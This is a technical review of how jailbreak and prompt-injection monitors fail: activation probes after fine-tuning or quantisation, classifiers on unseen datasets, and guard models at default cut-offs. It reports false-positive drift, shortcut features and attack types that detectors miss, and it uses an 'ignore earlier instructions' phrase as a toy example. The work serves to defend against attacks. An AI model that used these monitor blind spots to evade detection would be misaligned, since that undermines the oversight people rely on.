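In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on two models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The study covers 12 kinds of update, six layers and probes for four tasks, giving 2,520 results. Duan judges each probe by its AUROC, counting a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update as an operational failure.

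Some of the updates quantised the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds a small set of new weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

| Update | Results | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
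| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The probe's task affected the results almost as much as the update did. Probes for personal information had big drops in 57.1% of results, compared with 35.9% for probes that detect harmful prompts and 7.9% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. A jailbreak detector is closer to the last two, so the overall rates for fine-tuning probably overstate its risk of a big drop.

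Duan concluded that operators should recheck their probes after any fine-tuning, but that spot checks are enough after quantisation. Shire and Kim agree that operators should recheck probes after updates, but disagree with Duan about what to measure. They applied Duan's criteria to their own 18 cases, and none counted as a failed probe. The AUROC barely changed even in the case described earlier, where the FPR rose about fifteenfold.

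Duan evaluated quantisation using AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, and did not measure the FPR at a frozen threshold. An operator therefore can't assume that the old threshold still works on a quantised model.

AUROC also fell by different amounts after fine-tuning in the two studies. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B nine times with LoRA, and the median fall was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure. They could not explain the gap because the models, data, tasks and amounts of training all differed. The choice of layer may contribute, since Duan used six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer where the probe worked best before the update. At other layers in their first group of updates, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106.

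The content of the fine-tuning also mattered in those nine runs. Shire and Kim trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and on two safety datasets. With one of the safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, the average error in the FPR (on a logarithmic scale) was 5.5 to 5.8 times as large as with Alpaca. After 25 training steps, the FPR at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for Alpaca. More training did not make the error larger. Each result comes from a single training run, but an operator who fine-tunes a model to make it safer should not expect the old threshold to hold.

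### How the benign scores move

Most of the change in the FPR comes from two properties of the benign scores, their mean and their spread. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the values afterwards. Shire and Kim take each old score $s$ and predict the new one as

$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

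Suppose the benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives an FPR of 1%. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the FPR rises to 3.4%. If it also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the FPR reaches 6.4%. A threshold set for a 5% FPR would be 1.64, and the same two changes would raise its FPR to 17%. The update adds more false alarms at this threshold, but the resulting FPR is a smaller multiple of the target (3.4 rather than 6.4). This helps explain why fewer cases met the definition of damage at 5%.

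Shire and Kim recorded predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer before they had any scores from that group. The formula predicted the change in the FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them, but many were easy to predict because the FPR barely changed. Among the 22 where it changed more, the formula succeeded in 77.3%, compared with 40.9% for a version that used only the change in the mean. The formula needs scores from the new model, so it can explain the damage after an update but can't forecast it.

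It does suggest a cheap check. The operator runs the stored calibration prompts through the new model, computes the new mean and standard deviation, and estimates the FPR as the area of a bell curve above the old threshold $T$. The estimated change is

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim compared it with other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer.

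| Check | Damaged cases caught | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated change in FPR ($G$) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting how many stored prompts score above the old threshold works about as well as the formula and requires no statistics. Comparing the two models' hidden states directly is less useful. Between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models, a standard similarity measure was at least 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false positive rate roughly tripled after the update.

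### A direction that transfers and a threshold that does not

A linear probe measures how far a hidden state lies along one direction, and the threshold is a point on that line. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested separately how well the direction and the threshold transfer to new subject matter within the same model, Llama 3.2 1B. Their detector looks for violations of written rules rather than jailbreaks.

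They took the average hidden state of compliant examples, $\bar{a}^{+}$, and of violating examples, $\bar{a}^{-}$. The direction and the score are

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}^{+}-\bar{a}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{a}^{+}-\bar{a}^{-}\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = a(x)\cdot d$$

where $a(x)$ is the hidden state of the text $x$ at its last token. A high score here means compliance, so the detector flags low scores.

Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction and a threshold in each of 20 domains, including data protection, health privacy, finance and online platform policies. They then tested each pair on the other 19 domains, for a total of 380 combinations.

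| Measure | Same domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average, at least 0.79 in every combination |
| FPR of a threshold set for 5% | 5% | Median 7%, 95th percentile 26% to 31% |
| Average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency | 0.023 | 0.156 |

The direction lost almost no performance, but the threshold sometimes produced five or six times the intended rate of false alarms. Small samples can't explain the excess. Fifteen of the domains had 100 test pairs each, and with that many examples for both calibration and testing, chance would rarely push the false positive rate above about 12%.

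At a different threshold, halfway between the two classes, average accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, but in the worst combinations it was 0.556, barely better than guessing. That average would have looked acceptable, as would the median of 7%, but an operator who moves a threshold to one new domain can't predict the result from an average across domains.

The direction probably transfers because it picks up general signs of a violation. Deleting the rule from the text did not change the AUROC, and a single direction fitted on all 20 domains did as well as a separate one for each. The domains also come from one dataset with a common layout, which makes transfer easier.

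The direction also failed on less similar data. When Sadhu and colleagues fitted it on four compliance datasets and tested it on seven datasets of unsafe prompts and responses, the average AUROC was 0.552, close to chance.

### One percentile rule on three vision-language models

A threshold often fails to transfer between models, but an operator can reuse the rule that produced it. The detector in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of scores for safe inputs, which gives different thresholds for LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM.

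The numbers differ because of how the detector computes its score. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. The detector keeps the layers where this classifier is at least 90% accurate and collects their estimates in a list, $S$. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses the list and then tries to rebuild it, learns only from safe inputs. The score is the squared error of the rebuilt list $\hat{S}$:

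$$\delta = \lVert \hat{S}-S\rVert^2$$

The autoencoder reconstructs unusual lists less accurately, so they get higher scores. The error is summed over however many layers the detector keeps, and each model has its own classifiers and autoencoder. A score of 0.25 is therefore just below the threshold on LLaVA (0.253) but well above it on CogVLM (0.207).

Each model has its own threshold, so the developers' argument that their threshold generalises across models and attacks applies to the rule for setting it. They applied the same rule to every detector they compared, and their own detector had the highest average F1 on all three models. Its lead over the next best was 7.2% on Qwen2.5-VL, 45.6% on LLaVA and 133.2% on CogVLM.

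Some of the other detectors had an F1 near zero on certain attacks under the same rule. No threshold rule can fix a detector that ranks inputs poorly, and the AUROC for two of the six attacks, UMK and MML, shows how much the ranking can vary between models.

| Detector | Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | UMK | 0.035 | 0.944 | 0.658 |
| HiddenDetect | MML | 0.327 | 0.570 | 0.695 |
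| Autoencoder | UMK | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| Autoencoder | MML | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.880 |

GradSafe separated UMK attacks from safe inputs well on Qwen2.5-VL, but on LLaVA it gave almost every safe input a higher score than the attacks. An operator who moved it from Qwen2.5-VL to LLaVA and reset the threshold to get the intended number of false alarms would catch almost no UMK attacks.

The evidence that the rule controls false alarms is weaker than the evidence on attacks. The safe items for both calibration and testing came from MM-Vet2, a benchmark of questions about images, so the test does not show how the rule would perform on other safe inputs. An earlier version of the study, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives some indication. The detector's average AUROC was 0.9999 on every model with safe items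 from another benchmark, SEED-Bench, but between 0.968 and 0.982 with MM-Vet2 items and the same attacks. More of the MM-Vet2 items must therefore have scored as high as the attacks, and a threshold set on SEED-Bench would probably have flagged more than 10% of them.

Even with a perfectly matched source, 100 items give only a rough estimate of the 90th percentile, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%.

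### What to refit

The easiest repair after an update is to run the stored benign prompts through the new model and apply the quantile rule again. In Shire and Kim's first nine cases, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels. The stored and test prompts came from the same source, which an operator can't count on.

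Resetting the threshold also removes any extra detection that came with the false alarms. In the Mistral case with the largest rise in false alarms, the TPR rose from 39.6% to 79.1% after the update. The new threshold reduced it to 35.1%, slightly lower than before the update.

An operator without stored benign prompts might use recent traffic instead, setting the new threshold so that the share of new scores above it matches the share of old scores above the old threshold. This works if the proportion of attacks stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised that proportion from 1% to 5% between the two samples, the additional attacks made up most of the scores above the new threshold and pushed it higher. The FPR fell to less than a third of its target, and the TPR on one of the two datasets fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

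The operator has to score some labelled harmful prompts, as well as benign ones, to find out whether the harmful ones still score higher. If they don't, the probe itself needs fixing. Duan found that retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still in the hidden states but along a different direction. Retraining can need very little data. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their direction with ten pairs of examples on each of nine models, including six fine-tuned versions, and the AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original model's, though they used further labelled examples to choose the layer and threshold.

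Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. The method runs the same prompts through both models and fits a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, so that the old probe can be used with the new model. In one test, it repaired all 111 failing probes. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair and found that it preserved the AUROC but not the operating point. The FPR was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a general linear map and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. An operator who uses either map should still measure the FPR and reset the threshold if necessary.

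Operators of detectors that compare prompts with stored examples, such as MTK and GradSafe, also have to run those examples through the new model. The autoencoder detector needs new classifiers and a new autoencoder, which took its developers about 14 seconds to train per model.

Rerunning the old reference prompts on the new model may not be enough. The prompts that helped MTK catch SAA attacks on Llama-3 made MTK worse on Mistral, so the choice of prompts may need testing again on the new model.

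## Prompt classifiers tested on datasets they were not trained on

A detector can also fail when the target model stays the same but the prompts come from a new source. Developers usually train prompt classifiers on a mix of public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only benign prompts. A classifier can then score well by using clues to which dataset a prompt came from, which researchers call shortcuts, without learning what makes a prompt an attack.

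### How a classifier learns the dataset instead of the attack

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on two datasets of equal size. One contains ordinary emails, all of which begin with "Subject:". The other contains jailbreaks from a web forum, none of which do. Suppose also that 80% of the jailbreaks tell the reader to ignore earlier instructions, and that 5% of the emails do too. The classifier could learn either of two rules, with these accuracies:

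| Rule | New prompts from the same two datasets | Attacks hidden in emails | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag prompts without "Subject:" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flag prompts that say to ignore instructions | 87.5% | 80% | 95% |

The last two columns assume that the wording is as common in the new prompts as in the old ones. Training favours the first rule because it makes no mistakes on the training data. On the new prompts, the rule misses every attack hidden in an email and flags every ordinary question. A test on held-out prompts from the training datasets can't reveal this failure, since the rule makes no mistakes there either.

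If half of the prompts in each dataset were attacks, predictions based on the subject line would be right only 50% of the time, so training would not lead the classifier to use it. Shortcuts are therefore easiest to learn when a dataset is all malicious or all benign, though mixed datasets can contain subtler ones.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much ordinary tests overstate prompt classifiers' performance on new sources. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in an email. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17 for testing. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones.

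The main classifier is a linear probe that reads the hidden state of the last token in the user's message. In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin shuffled all the prompts before splitting them, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing works differently:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the dataset set aside.
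4. Repeat until each dataset has been left out once.
5. Calculate accuracy for each dataset, and the AUROC for all the scores together.

| Target model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The gap appears on all four models. Fomin also tested Llama-3.3-70B, which had an AUROC of 0.910 on left-out datasets. The size of its gap is unknown because Fomin did not run cross-validation on it. For Gemma and the two Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer that worked best on left-out datasets, which if anything makes their gaps look smaller.

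Pooling the scores also affects the AUROC, because each dataset's scores come from a different classifier. If one classifier gives higher scores to everything, the pooled AUROC can fall even if that classifier ranks the prompts in its dataset well. Ranking was also poor within some datasets. The AUROC was 0.655 on BIPIA, which contains emails, tables and code with planted instructions, compared with 0.994 on SafeGuard, a mixed set of injections and benign prompts.

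Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison at a fixed threshold of 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
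| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

Enron contains only benign emails, so every error on it is a false positive. The false-positive rate, calculated from accuracy, rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the classifier had not trained on Enron. On Mosscap, which contains only attempts to extract a password, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. These differences are approximate because the two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset. Accuracy also dropped sharply on Jayavibhav and Qualifire, so the problem is not limited to datasets with a single label.

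Detection rates on one dataset are a poor guide to rates on another, even a similar one. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but the classifier caught 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second. Detection rates also depend on the target model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in the results of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% of the injections with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

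The threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. The share of attacks in each dataset explains part of this spread. About 95% of the BIPIA prompts are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.98 there. A high share of attacks doesn't explain the low threshold on Deepset, where most prompts are benign.

### Features that depend on one dataset

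Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Using the same hidden states, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. A jailbreak detector could therefore use the dataset's identity, which is easy to find in the hidden states, as a shortcut.

To see whether attack classifiers use it, Fomin turned to sparse autoencoders. These convert a hidden state into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt, which are easier to interpret than the original numbers. Fomin trained a classifier on the features and calculated how much of each one's weight survives when a dataset is left out:

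$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ when training includes all datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when training leaves out dataset $i$. If leaving out one dataset drops a weight from 2.0 to 0.06, $r_j$ is at most 0.03. One feature on Llama-3.1-8B lost this much of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out of training.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if $r_j$ was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The Qwen models had no public autoencoder to test. The share depends on the cut-off, and on Llama it ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

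These features may not cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. Removing all 14 of them on Llama only lowered the average AUROC on mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole type of attack from training. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password attacks, for example, so a classifier trained without it has to recognise a type of attack it has barely seen. The gap therefore includes every effect of moving to a new source.

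Fomin also deleted the 16 directions in the hidden states that best distinguish the datasets, and average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions barely changed it. Deleting the dataset-distinguishing directions raised detection by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. This suggests that some directions help to identify both datasets and attacks. Fomin tried seven remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, and none raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

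### Other detectors on the same prompts

Fomin also ran Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta for jailbreaks and injections. As a third baseline, Fomin had Llama-3.1-8B itself label each prompt as safe or unsafe. For each comparison, Fomin reset the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false positive rate on benign datasets. The probe's scores come from leave-one-dataset-out testing.

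| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in documents | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

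At a false positive rate of 3% or more, the probe beat both alternatives on everything except harmful requests. At 0.4%, PromptGuard 2 caught more attacks than the probe in three of the four attack types. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Fomin chose the probe's thresholds using the same benign prompts as the test, which helps the probe, while the other detectors' developers may have trained on some of these datasets.

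Two other released classifiers made opposite errors. ProtectAI's caught only 8.0% of injections in documents, with an FPR of 4.2%. Deepset's caught over 99.9% of them but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. The judge has no adjustable threshold, but changing its instructions has a similar effect. On one set of injections and benign prompts, different wording raised its TPR from 11.0% to 93.0% and its FPR from 1.4% to 18.9%.

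### Prototypes in place of a trained classifier

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, asked whether a simpler decision rule transfers better. Their detector, JDPI, uses an embedding model, or encoder, which they fine-tune so that harmful texts lie close together and far from benign ones. They then divide each class into clusters and store the centre of each cluster as a prototype. The score of a new prompt is

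$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T}+e^{-d_b/T}}$$

where $d_h$ is the distance to the nearest harmful prototype, $d_b$ is the distance to the nearest benign one, and $T$ is a fitted constant. JDPI flags the prompt if $p$ is at least $\tau$, which is the same as

$$d_b - d_h \ge T\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the detector flags any prompt that is at least as close to a harmful prototype as to a benign one. JDPI doesn't need a trained classifier after the encoder, but it still has a threshold. Qiu and Li choose $T$ and $\tau$ to maximize accuracy on validation prompts from the source dataset.

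JDPI was compared with a logistic-regression classifier that uses the same encoder. Both were fitted on one of four datasets and tested on another, giving 12 transfers.

| Average over 12 transfers | Classifier | JDPI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.33% | 71.92% |
| AUROC | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| FPR | 47.31% | 32.63% |
| Missed attacks | 16.74% | 26.05% |

JDPI was more accurate in 8 of the 12 transfers, and its accuracy averaged 1.59 points higher across all 12. Most of the change in its error rates comes from a different operating point. If the attack and benign scores followed bell curves of equal width, raising the classifier's threshold until its FPR was 32.63% would have increased its share of missed attacks to about 28%. JDPI missed about 26%, so better separation of attacks from benign prompts accounts for only about two points. This estimate is rough because it treats the average of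 12 operating points as one operating point.

A detector's operating point can make it more accurate than another that ranks prompts slightly better. When Qiu and Li moved the detectors from TomGibbs, a set of disguised requests and conversations, to WildJailbreak, JDPI ranked prompts slightly worse than the classifier (0.654 compared with 0.666) but had higher accuracy (61.3% compared with 59.7%). Its FPR was 39.8%, compared with 72.0% for the classifier, but the published figures imply that it missed about 38% of attacks, compared with 10.8% for the classifier.

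The three transfers from TomGibbs account for almost 90% of JDPI's total gain in accuracy. Over the other nine transfers, JDPI's average advantage is only 0.23 points. The classifier fitted on TomGibbs flagged 72% to 91% of benign prompts in the other datasets, so a higher threshold would probably have helped it too.

Both detectors' scores fell on new datasets by far more than the gap between the two detectors. JDPI had an AUROC of 0.990 on WildJailbreak when fitted on that dataset, but the same detector scored 0.635 on BeaverTails. Some of this drop may come from the labels. BeaverTails labels question-answer pairs by whether the answer is safe in context, so a harmful question with a safe answer counts as benign. Two of the 12 transfers, those between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, may understate the drop because the datasets share some prompts.

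A threshold can also fail within a single dataset. Qiu and Li set thresholds on complete TomGibbs prompts, then applied them to conversations turn by turn, flagging a conversation if any turn crossed the threshold. The classifier flagged every benign conversation, while JDPI flagged 22.0% of them when it read all the user's turns so far. But JDPI's result depended on the encoder version. With the first version, it also flagged every benign conversation, and with one later version it was less accurate than the classifier.

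### Rankings that change with the test

Akinrele and Gowda compared prompt-injection detectors on four sets of test prompts. They trained on 694 prompts from three datasets. On 149 validation prompts, they chose the threshold that gave each detector the highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts. They repeated this with three random splits of the data.

The detectors include RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two language models fine-tuned as classifiers, and simpler detectors based on word frequencies or sentence embeddings. Some versions add hand-written rules that look for signs such as attempts to override earlier instructions. The table lists the best of these detectors on each test.

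| Test prompts | Highest macro-F1 | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | RoBERTa, with or without rules (0.954) | DeBERTa (74.4%) |
| HarmBench attacks, ordinary instructions | DeBERTa (0.753) | RoBERTa with rules (45.6%) |
| Injections, benign prompts with suspicious words | Word frequencies (0.808) | DeBERTa (35.2%) |
| Qualifire | Embeddings with rules (0.730) | RoBERTa with rules (11.8%) |

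The best detector depends on the test set and the measure, and on the prompts with suspicious words it also depends on the FPR limit. DeBERTa caught the most attacks at a 1% FPR, but at a 10% FPR the word-frequency detector caught 75.2% of attacks and DeBERTa caught 64.3%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because DeBERTa's TPR at a 5% FPR on that test averaged 60.0% with a standard deviation of 36.9 points across the three splits.

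Features that improve a detector's performance on one dataset can reduce it on another. When Akinrele and Gowda added checks for common attack phrases to the word-frequency detector, its macro-F1 on new prompts from the training datasets rose from 0.595 to 0.642. But when tested with benign prompts that contain suspicious words, its TPR at a 1% FPR fell from 23.2% to 1.1%.

In the second and third tests, all the attacks come from one dataset and all the benign prompts from another, so a detector could do well by picking up differences in style between the two without recognizing attacks. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that distinctive wording explains the word-frequency detector's success.

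Their TPRs at fixed FPRs also use thresholds taken from the test scores, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would stay within its target FPR. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this with three released detectors, setting each threshold for a 1% FPR on 399 benign prompts from Deepset and then leaving it unchanged.

| FPR at the frozen threshold | ProtectAI v2 | PromptGuard 2, large | PromptGuard 2, small |
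|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Benign prompts from a jailbreak dataset | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| BIPIA documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Benign prompts with suspicious words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The ProtectAI detector's false positive rate (FPR) was slightly above its budget on one new dataset and about 40 times the budget on the next two. An operator could not have predicted this from the Deepset prompts, on which all three detectors had the same FPR.

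### Training on broader data

Adding related datasets to the training data can improve detection on datasets the classifier hasn't seen, but it doesn't always. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the classifier could still learn about harmful requests from the other, and it caught 71.1% of such requests on average. When Fomin left out both, it caught only 44.6%. But detection on LLMail, itself left out of training, rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also removed the other two datasets of planted instructions.

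The form of the prompts added to a detector's training data can matter more than the number of attacks they contain. *Passing the Test You Trained On* examines PIGuard, a detector whose training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, where the injections appear in the output of software tools. Its training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks from InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When the InjecAgent attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had never seen. A Horizon-Labs detector trained on inputs resembling those an AI agent receives caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo, although its training data had no known overlap with that benchmark. It caught only 37.7% on BIPIA.

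Tests that hold out an attack type but keep the same data source may make a classifier look more general than it is. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tests a classifier on jailbreak types absent from its training data, with benign prompts from the original data. AUROC stays very high, but the share of missed attacks rises to 8%. The larger drops Fomin reports suggest that generalizing to a new source is often harder than generalizing to a new technique.

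Even after broader training, one threshold may not suit every source. In *Gate AI*, an evaluation of their company's own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) propose finding the threshold that gives the target FPR on each dataset, then measuring how much these thresholds vary. A large spread means that a single threshold will flag too many benign prompts from some sources and may miss attacks from others that a source-specific threshold would catch.

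Since no training set can cover every future attack, a second detector could look for unfamiliar inputs. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on data that excluded seven types of failure, including jailbreaks and deception. The guard models caught 39% of these failures on average. Adding detectors that measure perplexity and the distance of hidden states from the training data raised this to 45%, a larger gain than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters produced. But unfamiliar prompts are often harmless, so this approach can raise more false alarms when benign traffic changes. Feng and colleagues suggest adding such prompts to the training data as they appear.

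## Guard models with a default cut-off

Many developers release guard models with a default cut-off. An operator who keeps this default does no threshold calibration, so the false-positive rate (FPR) depends on how the guard happens to score that operator's traffic.

### How two token probabilities become a score

A guard model's training teaches it to write a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" after it reads a prompt or response. Before it writes this word, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compute the score from the logits of the two label words alone:

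$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_s$ are the logits for "unsafe" and "safe". If they are 3 and 1, the score is 0.88. The score is above 0.5 exactly when "unsafe" has the higher logit, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives the same verdict as having the guard output the more likely of the two words. An operator can use this cut-off without any data.

A cut-off of 0.5 also gives the fewest mistakes if the scores are accurate probabilities. But scores can only be accurate for a particular mix of safe and unsafe inputs. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) state in *Safety Reconstructed* that their guard's default cut-off assumes the two labels are equally common. Suppose a guard's scores are accurate on such an even mix, but only one prompt in a thousand is unsafe in real traffic. A prompt that scores 0.5 then has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, and a prompt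 would need to score 0.999 to have an even chance.

Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models at the default cut-off of 0.5. The PHTest dataset contains harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing a mosquito, so every flag on it is a false alarm. The SafeRLHF dataset contains responses, about half of them unsafe.

| Guard | FPR on PHTest | Area under precision-recall curve, SafeRLHF | F1, SafeRLHF |
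|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 2.5% | 0.909 | 0.262 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 5.2% | 0.967 | 0.886 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 19.8% | 0.978 | 0.897 |
| Granite Guardian 2B (IBM) | 72.1% | 0.958 | 0.891 |

The same cut-off gave one guard a false positive rate of 2.5% and another 72.1%. ShieldGemma ranked the SafeRLHF responses fairly well, but its F1 was far below the 0.67 that a guard would get by flagging everything. It needed a lower cut-off on that dataset, while Granite Guardian probably needed a higher one on PHTest.

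One guard may also need several cut-offs. *PGuard* (2026) sets a separate one for each of 29 risk categories. In one version of the guard, the cut-offs for text prompts range from 10% to 87%.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure a guard's probability calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The confidence of a verdict is the probability that the guard gives to the label it chose, so a score of 0.1 is a "safe" verdict with 90% confidence. To calculate the ECE, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

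$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\rvert$$

where $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Here is an example with 200 verdicts and two bins.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 150 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The ECE is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.18, or 16%. The guard is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the second, but the ECE adds the sizes of the two gaps and doesn't show their direction. A low ECE also doesn't mean that a guard is useful. If 90% of prompts are safe, a guard that labels every prompt "safe" with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero but catches no unsafe prompts.

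### Nine guards in 2024

Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine guards on 12 public benchmarks. The guards included WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, and three generations of Llama Guard. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for a guard called MD-Judge. Llama Guard, WildGuard and others gave most of their verdicts, including many wrong ones, with more than 90% confidence.

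The ECE also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on HarmBench, where all the requests are harmful. An error that large probably means the model labelled most of them safe with high confidence.

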